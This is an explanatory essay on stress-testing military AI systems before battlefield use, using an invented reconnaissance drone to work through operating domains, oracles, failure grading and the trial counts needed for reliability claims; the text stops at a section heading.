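# Stress-testing military algorithms before battlefield use

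## What the principle asks for

Stress-testing a military algorithm means running it near and beyond the limits of the conditions it was designed for, to find its failures before troops depend on it. Armed forces now use software that learned its behaviour from data, and nobody can check such software just by reading it, because no engineer wrote the rules it follows. The principle is that commanders should never trust an algorithm in battle until testers have stressed it in every way feasible. The origin of this wording has not been traced.

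In a 2019 submission collected in the Department of Defense's *Public Comments*, a member of the public wrote that people should be able to trust a weapon's algorithm to stay within an expected range of effects, and listed "algorithm stress testing" as part of the diligence this requires. *Human-centred Test and Evaluation of Military AI* (Helmer, Boardman et al., 2024) cites a more official text, the REAIM Call to Action, a 2023 statement on responsible AI in the military domain that calls for thorough research, testing and assurance before armed forces adopt AI. "Thorough" leaves the amount of testing open, just as "feasible" does.

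From here on, the example is an invented system, a small reconnaissance drone that films the ground. Software on board examines each frame and draws a box on an operator's screen around any armoured vehicle it finds. The operator looks at the box and decides whether to report the vehicle. The drone carries no weapon, but artillery may fire on what the operator reports.

### Which algorithms

The drone's recognition software sorts what a sensor picks up into classes. *The Practical Role of 'Test and Evaluation' in Military AI* (Callahan, 2025) describes a hard case for such software: a convoy of identical commercial pickup trucks in a region where both civilians and irregular fighters drive them. Callahan works for Scale AI, a company that builds AI evaluations, so his call for more testing also serves his employer, but the difficulty he describes is real. On a test range, at least, the testers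 know which trucks carry fighters and can count the software's errors.

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) quotes US Directive 3000.09, which defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. If the drone's software were part of an autonomous weapon, a wrong box would lead to a wrong strike, because no operator would be there to catch the error.

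Decision-support systems recommend targets or plans to a human who decides. AP's *As the Pentagon pushes for battlefield AI, some military leaders urge caution* (2026) describes a Georgetown University case study in which the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used AI to target artillery as efficiently as the best American unit of recent times, with 2,000 fewer service members. Newer planning tools use language models, and much of their output can't be checked against a set of correct answers, so two competent officers could mark the same answer differently. If a tool proposes a strike on a command post near a school, Callahan would have testers ask whether it also offers a smaller munition or another angle of attack, and whether it advises against the strike when the expected harm to civilians would be excessive.

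An agent is a language model with memory, tools and a control loop, which pursues a goal over many steps. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) report in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* that the US Department of War (as the Department of Defense now calls itself) launched a capability called Agent Network in June 2026. Its agents are to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and present commanders with options, and the department has promised rigorous testing. The principle depends on the system in the field being the same one that was stress-tested, but Richard and colleagues point out that an agent which retains memory is not the same system from one week to the next, even when nobody has declared a change to it.

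The Department of Defense guidebook covers autonomous systems that act physically in the world and excludes decision aids that do not. A separate guidebook covers AI-enabled systems. The example drone is hard to classify because it flies, but its software only draws a box on a screen.

### What trust permits

The guidebook separates trust from trustworthiness. Trust is a person's attitude, and it varies with experience, training and personality. Trustworthiness is a property of the system, and testers can measure it more objectively by checking whether the system performs, is safe and secure, and reports problems it cannot handle. Testing can establish that a system is trustworthy, and a commander who then trusts it will, in practice, skip a check they would otherwise make.

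People can rely on the drone's vehicle-detection software in different ways. An operator who watches all the footage and uses the software's boxes only to direct attention relies on it very little, because they may still notice a tank that it misses. An operator who stops watching footage without boxes, perhaps to handle four drones at once, relies on the software never to miss much. A headquarters that sends each box straight to the artillery relies on it not to mark a tractor as a tank. Good evidence that the software is suitable for one of these uses is not evidence that it is suitable for the others. Missed vehicles and false alarms are separate errors, and a developer can usually reduce either by accepting more of the other.

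The human's role is usually described as in, on or out of the loop. A human in the loop approves or rejects each recommendation, and a human on the loop monitors the system and steps in when necessary. With the human out of the loop, the system acts without oversight. The guidebook warns that a system may move between all three during a mission, so testers have to examine the transitions as well. Having a human in the loop does not guarantee judgement. In missile defence, for example, an operator may only have time to accept or refuse what the machine proposes.

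In May 2026, AP reported that Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of US Special Operations Command, could see a future in which AI determines what to hit, but said that humans must have confidence that it will deliver violence only where they intend. That standard is demanding about false alarms but doesn't cover targets the software misses. Callahan asks testers whether they can prove that this specific system, in this specific context, performs its task in line with the law. This narrower question is more useful because trust in an algorithm is only meaningful for a stated task and conditions.

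The principle also guards only against trusting too early, but a unit can lose by trusting too little. A targeting assistant is useless if its operators ignore it, according to *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (2025). Researchers call the tendency to accept a machine's wrong answer automation bias, and the tendency to reject its right answer algorithm aversion. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares the two in people from the United States Military Academy and in the general public. The academy's participants were better calibrated and less prone to automation bias, which is encouraging, though the result may not hold for sergeants or mid-career officers. Reducing one error did not automatically reduce the other. The study also warns that standard procedures may instruct personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, a risk that individual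 good sense cannot remove. A rule such as "trust it once it has passed" could become one of those procedures.

### The basic terms of testing

Richard and colleagues distinguish three activities that people conflate in everyday speech. Testing generates data about how a system behaves under stated conditions. Evaluation means judging those data against stated criteria. An authority, usually outside the test organisation, then decides whether to field the system, weighing that judgement alongside operational need, cost and schedule. A tester can therefore honestly report that a drone misses half of all vehicles under camouflage nets, and a commander can still decide to fly it.

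Verification checks whether a system meets its specification. Validation checks whether it does what its users need, in the most realistic environment that testers can achieve. The drone could pass verification by finding the "tracked armoured vehicles" named in its specification, but fail validation because the enemy's most dangerous vehicles run on wheels, or because so many boxes crowd the screen that operators stop looking at them.

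Engineers do developmental testing while they build a system. They control the conditions, find faults and fix them. In operational testing, typical military users operate the system under realistic conditions, often during an exercise.

In 2020 an algorithm flying a simulated F-16 beat an Air Force pilot 5–0 in the final of the AlphaDogfight Trials, run by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA. Afina (2020), in *Rage Against the Algorithm*, objected that the algorithm had full awareness of the situation and had trained repeatedly on the rules and limits of that one environment. The programme later moved to a real aircraft with a test pilot aboard. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics*, Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security recounts that the novel manoeuvres that had excited the developers in simulation gave the pilots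 reason to switch the autonomy off. Wallin does not say how many flights there were, so it is unclear how often this happened, but his account shows why he wants operators involved long before operational testing begins.

### Stress tests and acceptance tests

An acceptance test is the buyer's check that a product meets the agreed requirements under the agreed conditions. The contract for the drone might require the software to find nine in ten armoured vehicles by day, in clear weather, from below 1,000 metres. If the testers fly the drone past 200 vehicles in those conditions and the software finds 185, it passes and the buyer pays.

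A stress test tries to make a system fail by pushing it to the limits of its intended conditions and beyond. To test software that detects vehicles, for example, testers might dim the light, add smoke, throw nets over the vehicles, and park plywood decoys and burnt-out hulls among them. They want to find where the software stops working well, such as when it copes with nets at noon but finds only half of the netted vehicles at dusk. Failures are useful because they help locate that limit. A run without failures is harder to interpret, because the system may be robust or the testers may not have pushed it hard enough. Stress tests can take place in developmental or operational testing, and a system needs them even when it meets every requirement in its contract.

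Afina gives a civilian example of what happens without stress tests. Google Health built an algorithm to screen patients for diabetic eye disease, and it was over 90 per cent accurate in the laboratory. Outside the laboratory, it rejected more than a fifth of the scans because their quality was too low; the developers had trained it on good scans. Testing it on deliberately poor scans would probably have exposed the weakness before deployment.

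### Two readings of "feasible"

"Every way feasible" can describe the conditions or the tests. If it describes the conditions, the principle requires a test in every situation the system could feasibly meet. The Department of Defense guidebook lists weather, terrain, lighting, threats, friendly forces and many other factors, and estimates that they can combine in billions to trillions of ways, which is more than any programme of live tests could cover.

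When a system has too many possible states to test each one, engineers normally interpolate. If they have measured an aircraft's fuel consumption at two speeds, they can estimate it for a speed in between because the physics is well understood. According to the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, comprehensive testing of such a system is feasible only where testers can describe its performance well enough to interpolate. Machine learning lacks the underlying theory, and its systems often react chaotically to small changes in input. For example, software that finds tanks at noon and at dusk may miss them at four in the afternoon.

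Random sampling does not solve the problem either. The Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA) argues that it will fail for autonomous systems because nobody is likely to know how often each condition will occur, even before an adversary interferes. Simulation can run far more cases (the guidebook mentions trillions of scenarios), but it tests the software against a model of smoke or snow that may be wrong. Taken literally, then, this reading forbids commanders from ever trusting a learned system, and it would also rule out most of the complicated machines armies already use.

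If "feasible" describes the tests, the principle asks only that testers run every test they can. That standard is achievable, but it requires less testing when testers have fewer means. Ranges cost money and deadlines are fixed. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) says the need for test data can exceed what anyone can feasibly collect. According to a commentary in War on the Rocks, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the staff of the Pentagon's operational test office roughly in half in May 2025 and allowed seven days for the change. The office has since dropped nearly 100 programmes from its oversight list. On this reading, the cuts did not make the remaining tests less adequate, because the principle required fewer tests once fewer were feasible. Rivalry between states also reduces how much testing is feasible. Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first director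 of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, warned in Air & Space Forces Magazine that a race to field AI before China would leave troops to discover on the battlefield that systems do not work as intended.

The readings can lead to opposite decisions about the drone from the same test data. Suppose a brigade will leave in six weeks for mountains where snow covers the ground. Its test team has two drones and a dry lowland range in midsummer. The team flies every day, uses every vehicle, net and smoke generator it can borrow, and fixes the faults it finds. By the end, the software finds nine in ten vehicles, but the team has no images of vehicles in snow and no time to get any. If the principle is about tests, the team has done all it could and the commander may trust the software. If it is about conditions, the commander may not, because the brigade is certain to meet one that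 nobody has tested. If the brigade were leaving in two weeks instead of six, the commander could trust the software a month earlier under the reading about tests, after a third of the flying.

Neither version works alone, but comparing them identifies the conditions that the brigade will meet and the team could not test. Here, the main one is snow. The commander could let operators rely on the boxes below the snow line and have them watch all the footage above it. That decision depends on a list of the conditions the drone will meet. Someone has to write the list before anyone knows which tests the budget will allow, because otherwise the conditions that are expensive to test are the easiest to leave off.

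## Describing the conditions and defining failure

A system's operating domain is the list of conditions in which engineers intend it to work. For the reconnaissance drone, a first attempt might read "daylight, fair weather, open country". That is too vague to test against. Testers would disagree about whether a hazy afternoon counts as fair weather, and the description doesn't specify whether operators may rely on the boxes when the video link is slow or the enemy has put out decoys.

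### Factors and levels

Testers make a domain precise by splitting it into factors, the conditions that vary, and levels, the values that each factor can take. Weather is a factor, and falling snow is one of its levels. Testers can find the drone's factors by following the picture from the ground to the operator and asking what could go wrong at each stage. Terrain, weather and light change how a vehicle looks, and its crew may have hidden it or parked it beside an ambulance. The lens may be dirty, the radio link may drop frames, and the operator may be watching three other drones.

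Past failures also suggest factors to test. Automatic target recognition in the 1980s and 1990s worked poorly when weather, lighting or terrain changed, as Pierson recounts in *Sensing the Threat* (2026). Pierson is a former director for analysis at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which studies satellite and aerial images for the US government. She adds that developers have to keep updating their labelled images as enemies field new equipment variants and camouflage. Her paper argues for much wider use of such software, so she has little reason to exaggerate its weaknesses.

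The list of conditions should therefore include the age of the data, in target databases as well as training images. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, relaying a 2026 report by the Los Angeles Times, describes ageing target databases and a missed note that one target was a school. US investigators thought American forces were probably responsible for striking the school. Small Wars Journal's *Algorithmic Fratricide* (2025), an opinion piece, calls for tests with allied and captured vehicles, degraded or spoofed sensors, and stale data after communications fail.

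The table below lists ten factors for the drone, with four levels each. The levels in italics lie outside its first operating domain, and testers include them because a stress test has to go past that domain's limits.

| Factor | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terrain | Farmland | Forest | Town | *Snow-covered mountain* |
| Weather | Clear | Rain | Fog | *Falling snow* |
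| Light | Midday | Low sun with long shadows | Dusk | Night |
| Sensor state | Colour camera, clean lens | Colour camera, dirty lens | Thermal camera, clean lens | Thermal camera, dirty lens |
| Communications | Full video | Video with a five-second delay | Still frames only | *No link* |
| Target type | Tank | Tracked troop carrier | Wheeled armoured vehicle | No target |
| Allied and civilian objects | None | Tractors and lorries | Ambulance | Allied armoured vehicle |
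| Enemy measures | None | Camouflage net | Smoke | Decoy |
| Operator workload | One drone | Two drones | Four drones | *Four drones and a radio to answer* |
| Data age (newest training images) | Under 1 month | 1 to 6 months | 6 to 24 months | *Over 24 months* |

The words in the cells still need numerical definitions. The team could define dusk by a light-meter reading, and fog by the distance at which a person loses sight of a black board. Levels are most useful near the point where the team expects performance to change. If the software works when visibility is 500 metres but fails at 100, testing at five and ten kilometres would not reveal the change.

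"Snow-covered mountain" is a compromise that combines steep ground with white ground, because the brigade will meet them together. A team that wanted to separate their effects would need an eleventh factor. "No target" is included as a type of target because without empty scenes the team would learn much less about false alarms.

The team then rules out combinations that can't happen. Thick fog scatters sunlight, so it never occurs with long, sharp shadows. Ten factors with four levels each give 4<sup>10</sup>, or 1,048,576, combinations, and excluding that one pair removes 65,536 of them. Because each exclusion saves so many tests, people may exclude too much. The team should keep night with the colour camera, because the drone's switch to its thermal camera at night can stick. It should also keep a tank beside an ambulance, even if it is sure that no enemy would park there. A net with no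 target is possible too, because soldiers can hang one over a pile of logs.

### When the enemy picks the conditions

Engineers of driverless cars write similar lists, which they call operational design domains. SAE J3016, SAE International's vocabulary for driving automation, defines the term as the operating conditions for which a driving system or feature was designed. These include limits on environment, geography and time of day, and the presence or absence of certain traffic or road features. ISO 34503, an international standard from 2023, sorts the conditions into scenery (such as junctions), environment (such as rain) and dynamic elements (such as other traffic). Most of the drone's factors would fit that scheme, but enemy measures would not fit easily.

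A brigade has much less choice about where and when it operates than a driverless taxi company, which can choose its streets and keep its cars in the garage when it snows. The larger difference is that an enemy, unlike the weather, can exploit a system's weaknesses. An enemy who discovers that the drone misses netted vehicles at dusk will hang up nets and move at dusk. A condition that was rare when the team wrote its list can therefore become common because the system handles it badly, so the team can't leave a condition out just because it is rare.

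The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the text of Directive 3000.09, requires tests that give confidence that a weapon will work "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". Its definition of failure includes loss of function caused by jamming, spoofing, decoys or unanticipated situations on the battlefield. Under that definition, an autonomous weapon that fires at a plywood tank has failed, and its maker can't excuse the shot by saying that the enemy took the weapon outside its domain. The directive excludes unarmed platforms, so it does not bind the drone's developers, but their test team would benefit from using the same definition.

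The row for enemy measures is therefore never complete. Intelligence officers can add measures the enemy has already used, and a live opposing force can reveal others the team did not think of.

### Outside the domain

The team must also specify what the system does when conditions fall outside the domain. Under SAE J3016, a car with conditional automation asks the driver to take over, while a more highly automated one must reach a safer state on its own, such as by stopping at the roadside. Similarly, the Department of Defense directive requires a weapon to end an engagement or get further input from the operator if it cannot complete the engagement within the time, area and other limits that the commander and operator intended.

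Stopping is a less reliable response for the drone. If the software stops drawing boxes when the drone flies into falling snow, the operator's screen looks the same as it would if there were no enemy vehicles below. A better rule is for the software to stop, cover part of the picture with a warning and sound a tone, so the operator knows to search the footage unaided. An operator with four drones can't search the footage from all of them, so the rule should also specify which drones to bring home.

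Any such rule depends on detecting the change. The camera can measure the light, and a clock can track the age of the training images. The drone can't detect a convincing decoy, because its software mistakes the decoy for a real target. People have to apply the limits that the drone can't sense. For example, a mission planner can compare the route with the snow line before take-off. Testers should check these rules as well as the boxes the software draws, by flying the drone outside its domain and seeing whether the warning appears.

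A test that the US Air Force described in 2021 shows why a team should not depend on the software's own confidence score as an alarm, even though most recognition software already produces one.

### Two cases of missing conditions

*This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, a Defense One article, reports a test described by Major General Daniel Simpson, then the Air Force's assistant deputy chief of staff for intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance. An experimental target-recognition program performed well at first, on data from a sensor that viewed a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. It then received data from a different sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead. Simpson said the program was accurate "maybe about 25 percent of the time" on this data, although its confidence scores implied 90 per cent accuracy.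 An alarm triggered by low confidence would probably have missed most of the errors.

Simpson blamed the training data. In the same report, Missy Cummings, a researcher and former Navy aviator, explained more generally that software becomes brittle when its training images come mostly from one viewpoint, and that armed forces often have plenty of images of one type and few of any other. Developers of driverless cars can film more pedestrians, but it is much harder to film Russian or Chinese missiles from a new angle.

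Simpson's figure was a spoken estimate, and the report does not include the number of images. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so his account does not show which change caused the failure. Later versions are less precise. Air Force Times attributed the 25 per cent to "real conditions", although Simpson described a switch from one set of sensor data to another.

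The drone's table has no row for camera angle or for the number of vehicles in view, although the Air Force test changed both, along with the sensor. Writing a fixed limit into the domain, such as a camera that always points 45 degrees down, could deal with the angle, and filming vehicles both singly and in columns could deal with the number. Conditions that everyone expects to stay constant are easy to forget, so they need to be written down as much as those that vary.

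The second case concerns Maven, a Pentagon project that began in 2017 with software to find objects in drone video. Toh and Ayoub (2026), in *The Business of Military AI*, relay figures that Bloomberg published in 2024. Maven correctly identified a tank about 60 per cent of the time in near-perfect conditions and 30 per cent of the time in falling snow. Soldiers were correct 84 per cent of the time. War on the Rocks gives the same 60 and 84 per cent, from evaluations by the 18th Airborne Corps, but for "objects" rather than tanks. Software can be good at finding lorries and poor at finding tanks, so a score for objects may not apply to tanks. Toh and Ayoub give no score for soldiers in snow, so the figures don't show whether soldiers would still do better than Maven there.

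Snow was a known weakness of the AI. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book on Maven, says the AI was not adapted to Ukraine, snow or tanks when American staff set up a targeting cell to help Ukraine in February 2022. The staff collected more satellite images and had companies retrain the algorithms overnight, partly on the long column of Russian tanks heading for Kyiv. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) reports that by May the corps was often passing possible targets to the Ukrainians, with 267 on its busiest day. Engineers could evidently fix much of the problem once they knew about it, but they did so during a war. The later figure for snow suggests that some of the weakness remained, though it is unclear which version of the software the evaluators tested.

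An accuracy rate means little without the conditions in which it was measured, as older figures for Maven show. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* repeats a report that the algorithm identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80 per cent accuracy a week into combat trials. Kraus, reviewing Manson's book, writes that more than half of Maven's detections were wrong during its early use in Somalia. Both could be true, because the first figure may describe how many objects the software named correctly, while the second describes how many of its alerts were mistaken, and the footage may have been different.

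The 2024 accuracy results appear to be the most recent made public, according to War on the Rocks (2026), which adds that nobody outside the programme can say whether the gap with human analysts has since closed. Officials mostly publish information about speed and scale. In Breaking Defense (2025), NGA's director said that Maven had helped one targeting cell cut its work from hours to minutes in an exercise. More than 100,000 personnel now use the Maven Smart System, the platform that grew out of the project, according to Harper's *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026). NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* claims "high accuracy" for the software. The agency has also accredited two image-analysis models against formal criteria, one of them from its own Maven programme, according to MeriTalk's *NGA expands Maven AI system in year of AI Whitworth says*. Internal figures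 therefore probably exist, and a commander planning to rely on Maven in snow should ask for them.

### Who knows the right answer

Every accuracy figure depends on an oracle, the rule or person that decides whether an output was right. On a test range, the drone's team has a good oracle because the testers parked the vehicles themselves and can put a satellite tracker on each. Footage from a real war has no such record, so a person has to label the images and can make mistakes.

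If one person as accurate as the soldiers, who scored 84 per cent, labelled the test images, flawless software would also score only 84 per cent because it would disagree with every wrong label, while software that copied all of the labeller's mistakes would score 100 per cent. Two people who label the images separately and then compare their labels will catch many mistakes, but neither will find a tank that a net hides completely. The team should mark doubtful images as unknown and, where possible, check them against another sensor or a later visit to the site.

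The right answer also depends on what the user needs. Pierson notes that an analyst may only need to know that an object is a tank, whereas targeting may require telling a T-72 from a T-90, both Russian designs. A labeller who can recognise a tank may be unable to tell the two models apart. Small Wars Journal describes a harder hypothetical case, in which allied troops drive a T-72 and the software marks it as hostile with 89 per cent confidence. The picture may contain nothing that shows whose tank it is. Only a record of where allied units were at the time could show that, so testing whether the software correctly labels a tank as hostile requires a different oracle from testing whether it recognises a tank.

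Battle plans are even harder. In a US Air Force exercise called DASH-2, human staff and AI tools each planned strikes on a given set of targets with given aircraft and weapons. The staff produced three plans in about 16 minutes and the AI tools produced ten in about eight seconds, but some of the AI plans would not have worked, according to ThreatBeat's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can*, relaying a Breaking Defense report.

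Unworkable plans are the easiest to mark. A checker can show that an aircraft lacks the fuel to come home, or that a bomb can't break through a bunker's roof. Nobody knows which of the remaining plans is best, because a commander carries out only one and a good plan can still lose to a lucky enemy. Testers can ask experienced officers to mark plans without knowing who wrote them, or play the plans out in a war game. The officers' marks are opinions and the game's results depend on its rules, but either method is better than counting plans per second. If an officer needs five minutes to mark each plan, ten plans take 50 minutes, about three times as long as the staff needed to write their own.

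Luke Cropsey, an Air Force general responsible for battle networks, prefers to give AI small tasks. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, he says that in narrow uses people still have "a fairly good intuition" of what the results should look like, and can check the AI's work. An officer can quickly see that a refuelling schedule sends two aircraft to the same tanker at once, but can't check a plan for a month-long campaign as quickly. The operating domain of a planning tool should therefore limit the size of the problems that staff give it. For an agent with memory, it should also cover conditions that the agent creates for itself, such as its old notes.

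### Grading failures

After the team identifies the wrong outputs, it must decide how much each error matters. Suppose two versions of the drone's software each make ten errors in 200 scenes. Version A misses ten tanks, while version B misses two tanks and draws boxes around eight ambulances. Both have an error rate of 5 per cent, but a commander would use them very differently and might not use version B at all.

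The usual American scale for such judgements is Military Standard 882E, which Directive 3000.09 prescribes for the safety of autonomous weapons. It sorts accidents into four categories, from catastrophic to negligible, and treats any accident that could kill someone as catastrophic. Engineers find that useful for a faulty wheel brake. It does little for the drone, because a missed tank and a boxed ambulance can both lead to deaths and so both land in the top category. The team needs grades that fit its own errors, such as these:

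| Grade | Error | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Box around an ambulance, a civilian vehicle or an allied vehicle | Artillery fires on people it should not attack |
| 2 | No box around an armoured vehicle | Troops advance into its fire |
| 3 | Box around a decoy or a wreck | Artillery wastes shells and reveals its position |
| 4 | Box around the right vehicle with the wrong type | The operator corrects the report |

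The order of the first two grades is debatable, since a missed tank may kill more people than a shell that hits an ambulance. The wording of Directive 3000.09 somewhat favours putting wrongful attacks first. It describes minimising failure as reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels "while meeting mission objectives", and adds that this does not mean never engaging targets. The need to hit targets therefore limits how cautious a system can be. The commander and a legal adviser should settle the order before the tests begin, because once they have seen the errors, they will be tempted to call them minor.

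Grades also depend on how and where a unit uses the system. A missed tank is less serious if the operator is watching all the footage anyway. Manson reports that people in the US military have told her that in a Pacific war they would accept an algorithm that detects a vessel without identifying it, provided civilian ships had had time to leave the area. They would not accept this in a city. Their argument assumes the area is empty, but friendly forces may still be in it. In March 2003 an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission over Iraq and killed both crew. According to Small Wars Journal, the inquiry found faults in the identification logic, the procedures and the equipment.

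The drone's test report should give a separate count for each grade in each condition. An entry such as "two boxed ambulances in 60 scenes at dusk" is more useful to the brigade than a single accuracy figure for the whole trial, and it includes the number of scenes, which a commander needs to judge how much to trust the result.

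## How many tests a claim needs, and why testing everything is impossible

Even a tiny program can have too many inputs to test them all. A program that adds two 32-bit whole numbers accepts 2<sup>64</sup> possible pairs, and a computer that checked a billion pairs a second would need about 585 years to finish. An engineer can instead read the program and prove that it works for every pair. Nobody can do that for software trained on pictures to find tanks, so its testers have to rely much more on trials.

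The drone's table of factors has only about a million combinations, but each covers an unlimited number of scenes. A tank on farmland at dusk can face any direction and stand at any distance from a hedge, and the light keeps changing until night. Success on one picture would not show that the software works in that combination. The team has to test a sample of scenes and work out how much it can conclude from the results.

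### Trials without a failure

Suppose the team wants to show that the software draws a box around an ambulance in fewer than 1 in 100 scenes that contain one. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of getting through one scene without a failure is 1 − p. If the scenes are independent, the chance of getting through n of them is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. The team chooses α, the largest chance it will accept of passing software that is too bad, and runs enough trials to bring (1 − p)<sup>n</sup> down to α:

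n = ln(α) / ln(1 − p)

For 95 per cent confidence, α is 0.05. With p at 0.01, n comes to 298.1, so the team needs 299 trials. Software that fails in 1 scene in 100, or more often, would pass all 299 at most 5 per cent of the time. The probability that the software is good also depends on how good it seemed before the test, so passing does not make that probability 95 per cent. At 95 per cent confidence, the number of trials needed is roughly three divided by the failure rate.

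If one trial fails, the team needs more trials to support the same claim. It must add the chance of exactly one failure, np(1 − p)<sup>n−1</sup>, to the chance of none, and the sum falls to 5 per cent only after 473 trials. With two failures, the team needs 628 trials.

| Claim, at 95% confidence | Trials with no failures | Trials with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 1 failure in 100 | 299 | 473 |
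| Fewer than 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,742 |
| Fewer than 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 47,437 |

Before testing starts, the team should decide how many failures it will allow. If it discards the results after each failure and starts a new run of 299 scenes, software that fails in 1 scene in 100 has a better than even chance of passing within 14 runs.

These calculations make some ordinary results look weaker. The drone's contract required the software to find nine vehicles in ten, and it passed by finding 185 out of 200. Software that misses exactly one vehicle in ten would do at least that well about one time in seven. To show nine in ten with 95 per cent confidence, the drone's software would have needed to find at least 188. Two boxed ambulances in 60 scenes at dusk is a rate of about 3 per cent, but 60 scenes are too few to rule out a true rate of 10 per cent.

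If the team can stage 50 scenes a day, it will have 2,100 by the time the brigade leaves in six weeks. If none produces a failure, the team could claim fewer than 1 failure in 700 across the whole mix of conditions. It could instead divide the scenes evenly among seven conditions and claim fewer than 1 in 100 in each. It can't do both, and a commander worried about one particular condition will probably prefer the seven separate claims.

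Running 299 trials in every cell of the table would take about 314 million scenes, or 17,000 years at 50 a day. Leaving out the impossible pairing of fog and long shadows removes only about 20 million scenes. Even with all 314 million, about 52,000 cells would pass by luck if the software failed in 1 scene in 100 in every cell.

### Failures too rare to find by testing

Some systems must meet far stricter limits, such as one failure per billion hours, a figure familiar from civil aviation. By the same rule, showing this at 95 per cent confidence takes about 3 billion hours of testing without a failure. Ten thousand copies running day and night would need 34 years.

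In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA engineers Butler and Finelli considered a slightly stricter requirement, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour mission. Such a system would fail about once in 10 billion hours. Testers running one copy would wait 1.1 million years on average to see a failure, and testers running 10,000 copies would wait 114 years. One failure would still be too little evidence to estimate the rate well.

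Butler and Finelli then looked for shortcuts. One is to fix each fault as it appears, plot the falling failure rate and extend the line. In data from an earlier experiment, one program's failure rate fell from 98 per cent of inputs to less than 0.1 per cent as programmers removed its faults. Butler and Finelli extended that line to the required rate and found that the programmers would have to remove 23 faults, and that the 23rd would take about 340,000 years to appear.

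The waits between failures grow because the faults that cause the most failures tend to appear early, leaving the rare ones until last. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, describe tests of a command-and-control system in which total test time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, but the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. They also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

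Another shortcut is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and let the versions vote. If each version fails on one input in a million, and the failures are independent, at least two will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are hard for every version, so one version's failure makes another's more likely. If two companies both lack pictures of tanks in snow, their recognition programs will probably miss the same tanks.

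Butler and Finelli allow an exception for a system that receives inputs slowly in use but can run quickly in tests. If it gets one input a day and a test takes a tenth of a second, checking their one-in-a-billion requirement takes more than 400 million inputs and about 1.3 years. The exception doesn't help with a planning tool, even if a headquarters asks it for only one plan a day, because someone has to judge every answer. At five minutes a plan, that would take one officer nearly 4,000 years.

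Two decades later, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, still held to their basic conclusion. They accepted that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests possible, but it is then uncertain whether the simulated set-up and the oracle are right. They also denied other writers' claim that they had set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show. The limit depends on the system and on the evidence people can collect about it.

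The drone's requirement is far looser than a billion hours between failures. Military systems often have looser safety requirements than similar civil ones, as Littlewood and Strigini noted in 1993, because armed forces also need sophisticated technology to protect themselves from the enemy. But even a moderate requirement can take too long to demonstrate. If the brigade's drones film 20,000 scenes with ambulances in a year, a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 would still mean about two boxed ambulances. Demonstrating that rate would take 29,956 failure-free trials. The team would need 600 days to run them, and the brigade expects it to finish in six weeks.

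### How far a driverless car must drive

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, applied the failure-free rule to driverless cars. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95 per cent confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour, would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

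That assumes the cars kill no one. If they sometimes do, and the company wants to estimate the death rate to within 20 per cent, it needs about 8.8 billion miles. To have an 80 per cent chance of showing that cars 20 per cent safer than human drivers really are safer, it needs about 11 billion miles, or five centuries of driving with the same fleet. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not show that the cars were safe enough before people started using them.

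Claims about more common events take far less driving to test. For reported injuries, the failure-free distance is 3.9 million miles, and for reported crashes it is 1.6 million. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) reports that Waymo, a driverless car company, had covered more than 20 million miles on public roads by 2020. That was enough to test a claim about injuries but less than a tenth of the distance needed for a claim about deaths. The drone's team faces a similar choice, because boxes around tractors are easier to count than boxes around ambulances. However, a low error rate for tractors suggests a low rate for ambulances only if the software confuses both with armour for the same reasons.

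A contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 thread on a mailing list for safety engineers, criticises the choice of 100 cars, calculating that 100,000 cars driven for an hour a day, 250 days a year, would cover the 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. The calculation is correct, and larger fleets have made some of RAND's timescales obsolete. But a company that runs 100,000 cars has normally put them into public use already, so the evidence comes too late to inform that decision. An army could collect data from thousands of drones at war in the same way, though it could judge less reliably than on a test range whether the algorithm had behaved correctly.

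### When the sums do not apply

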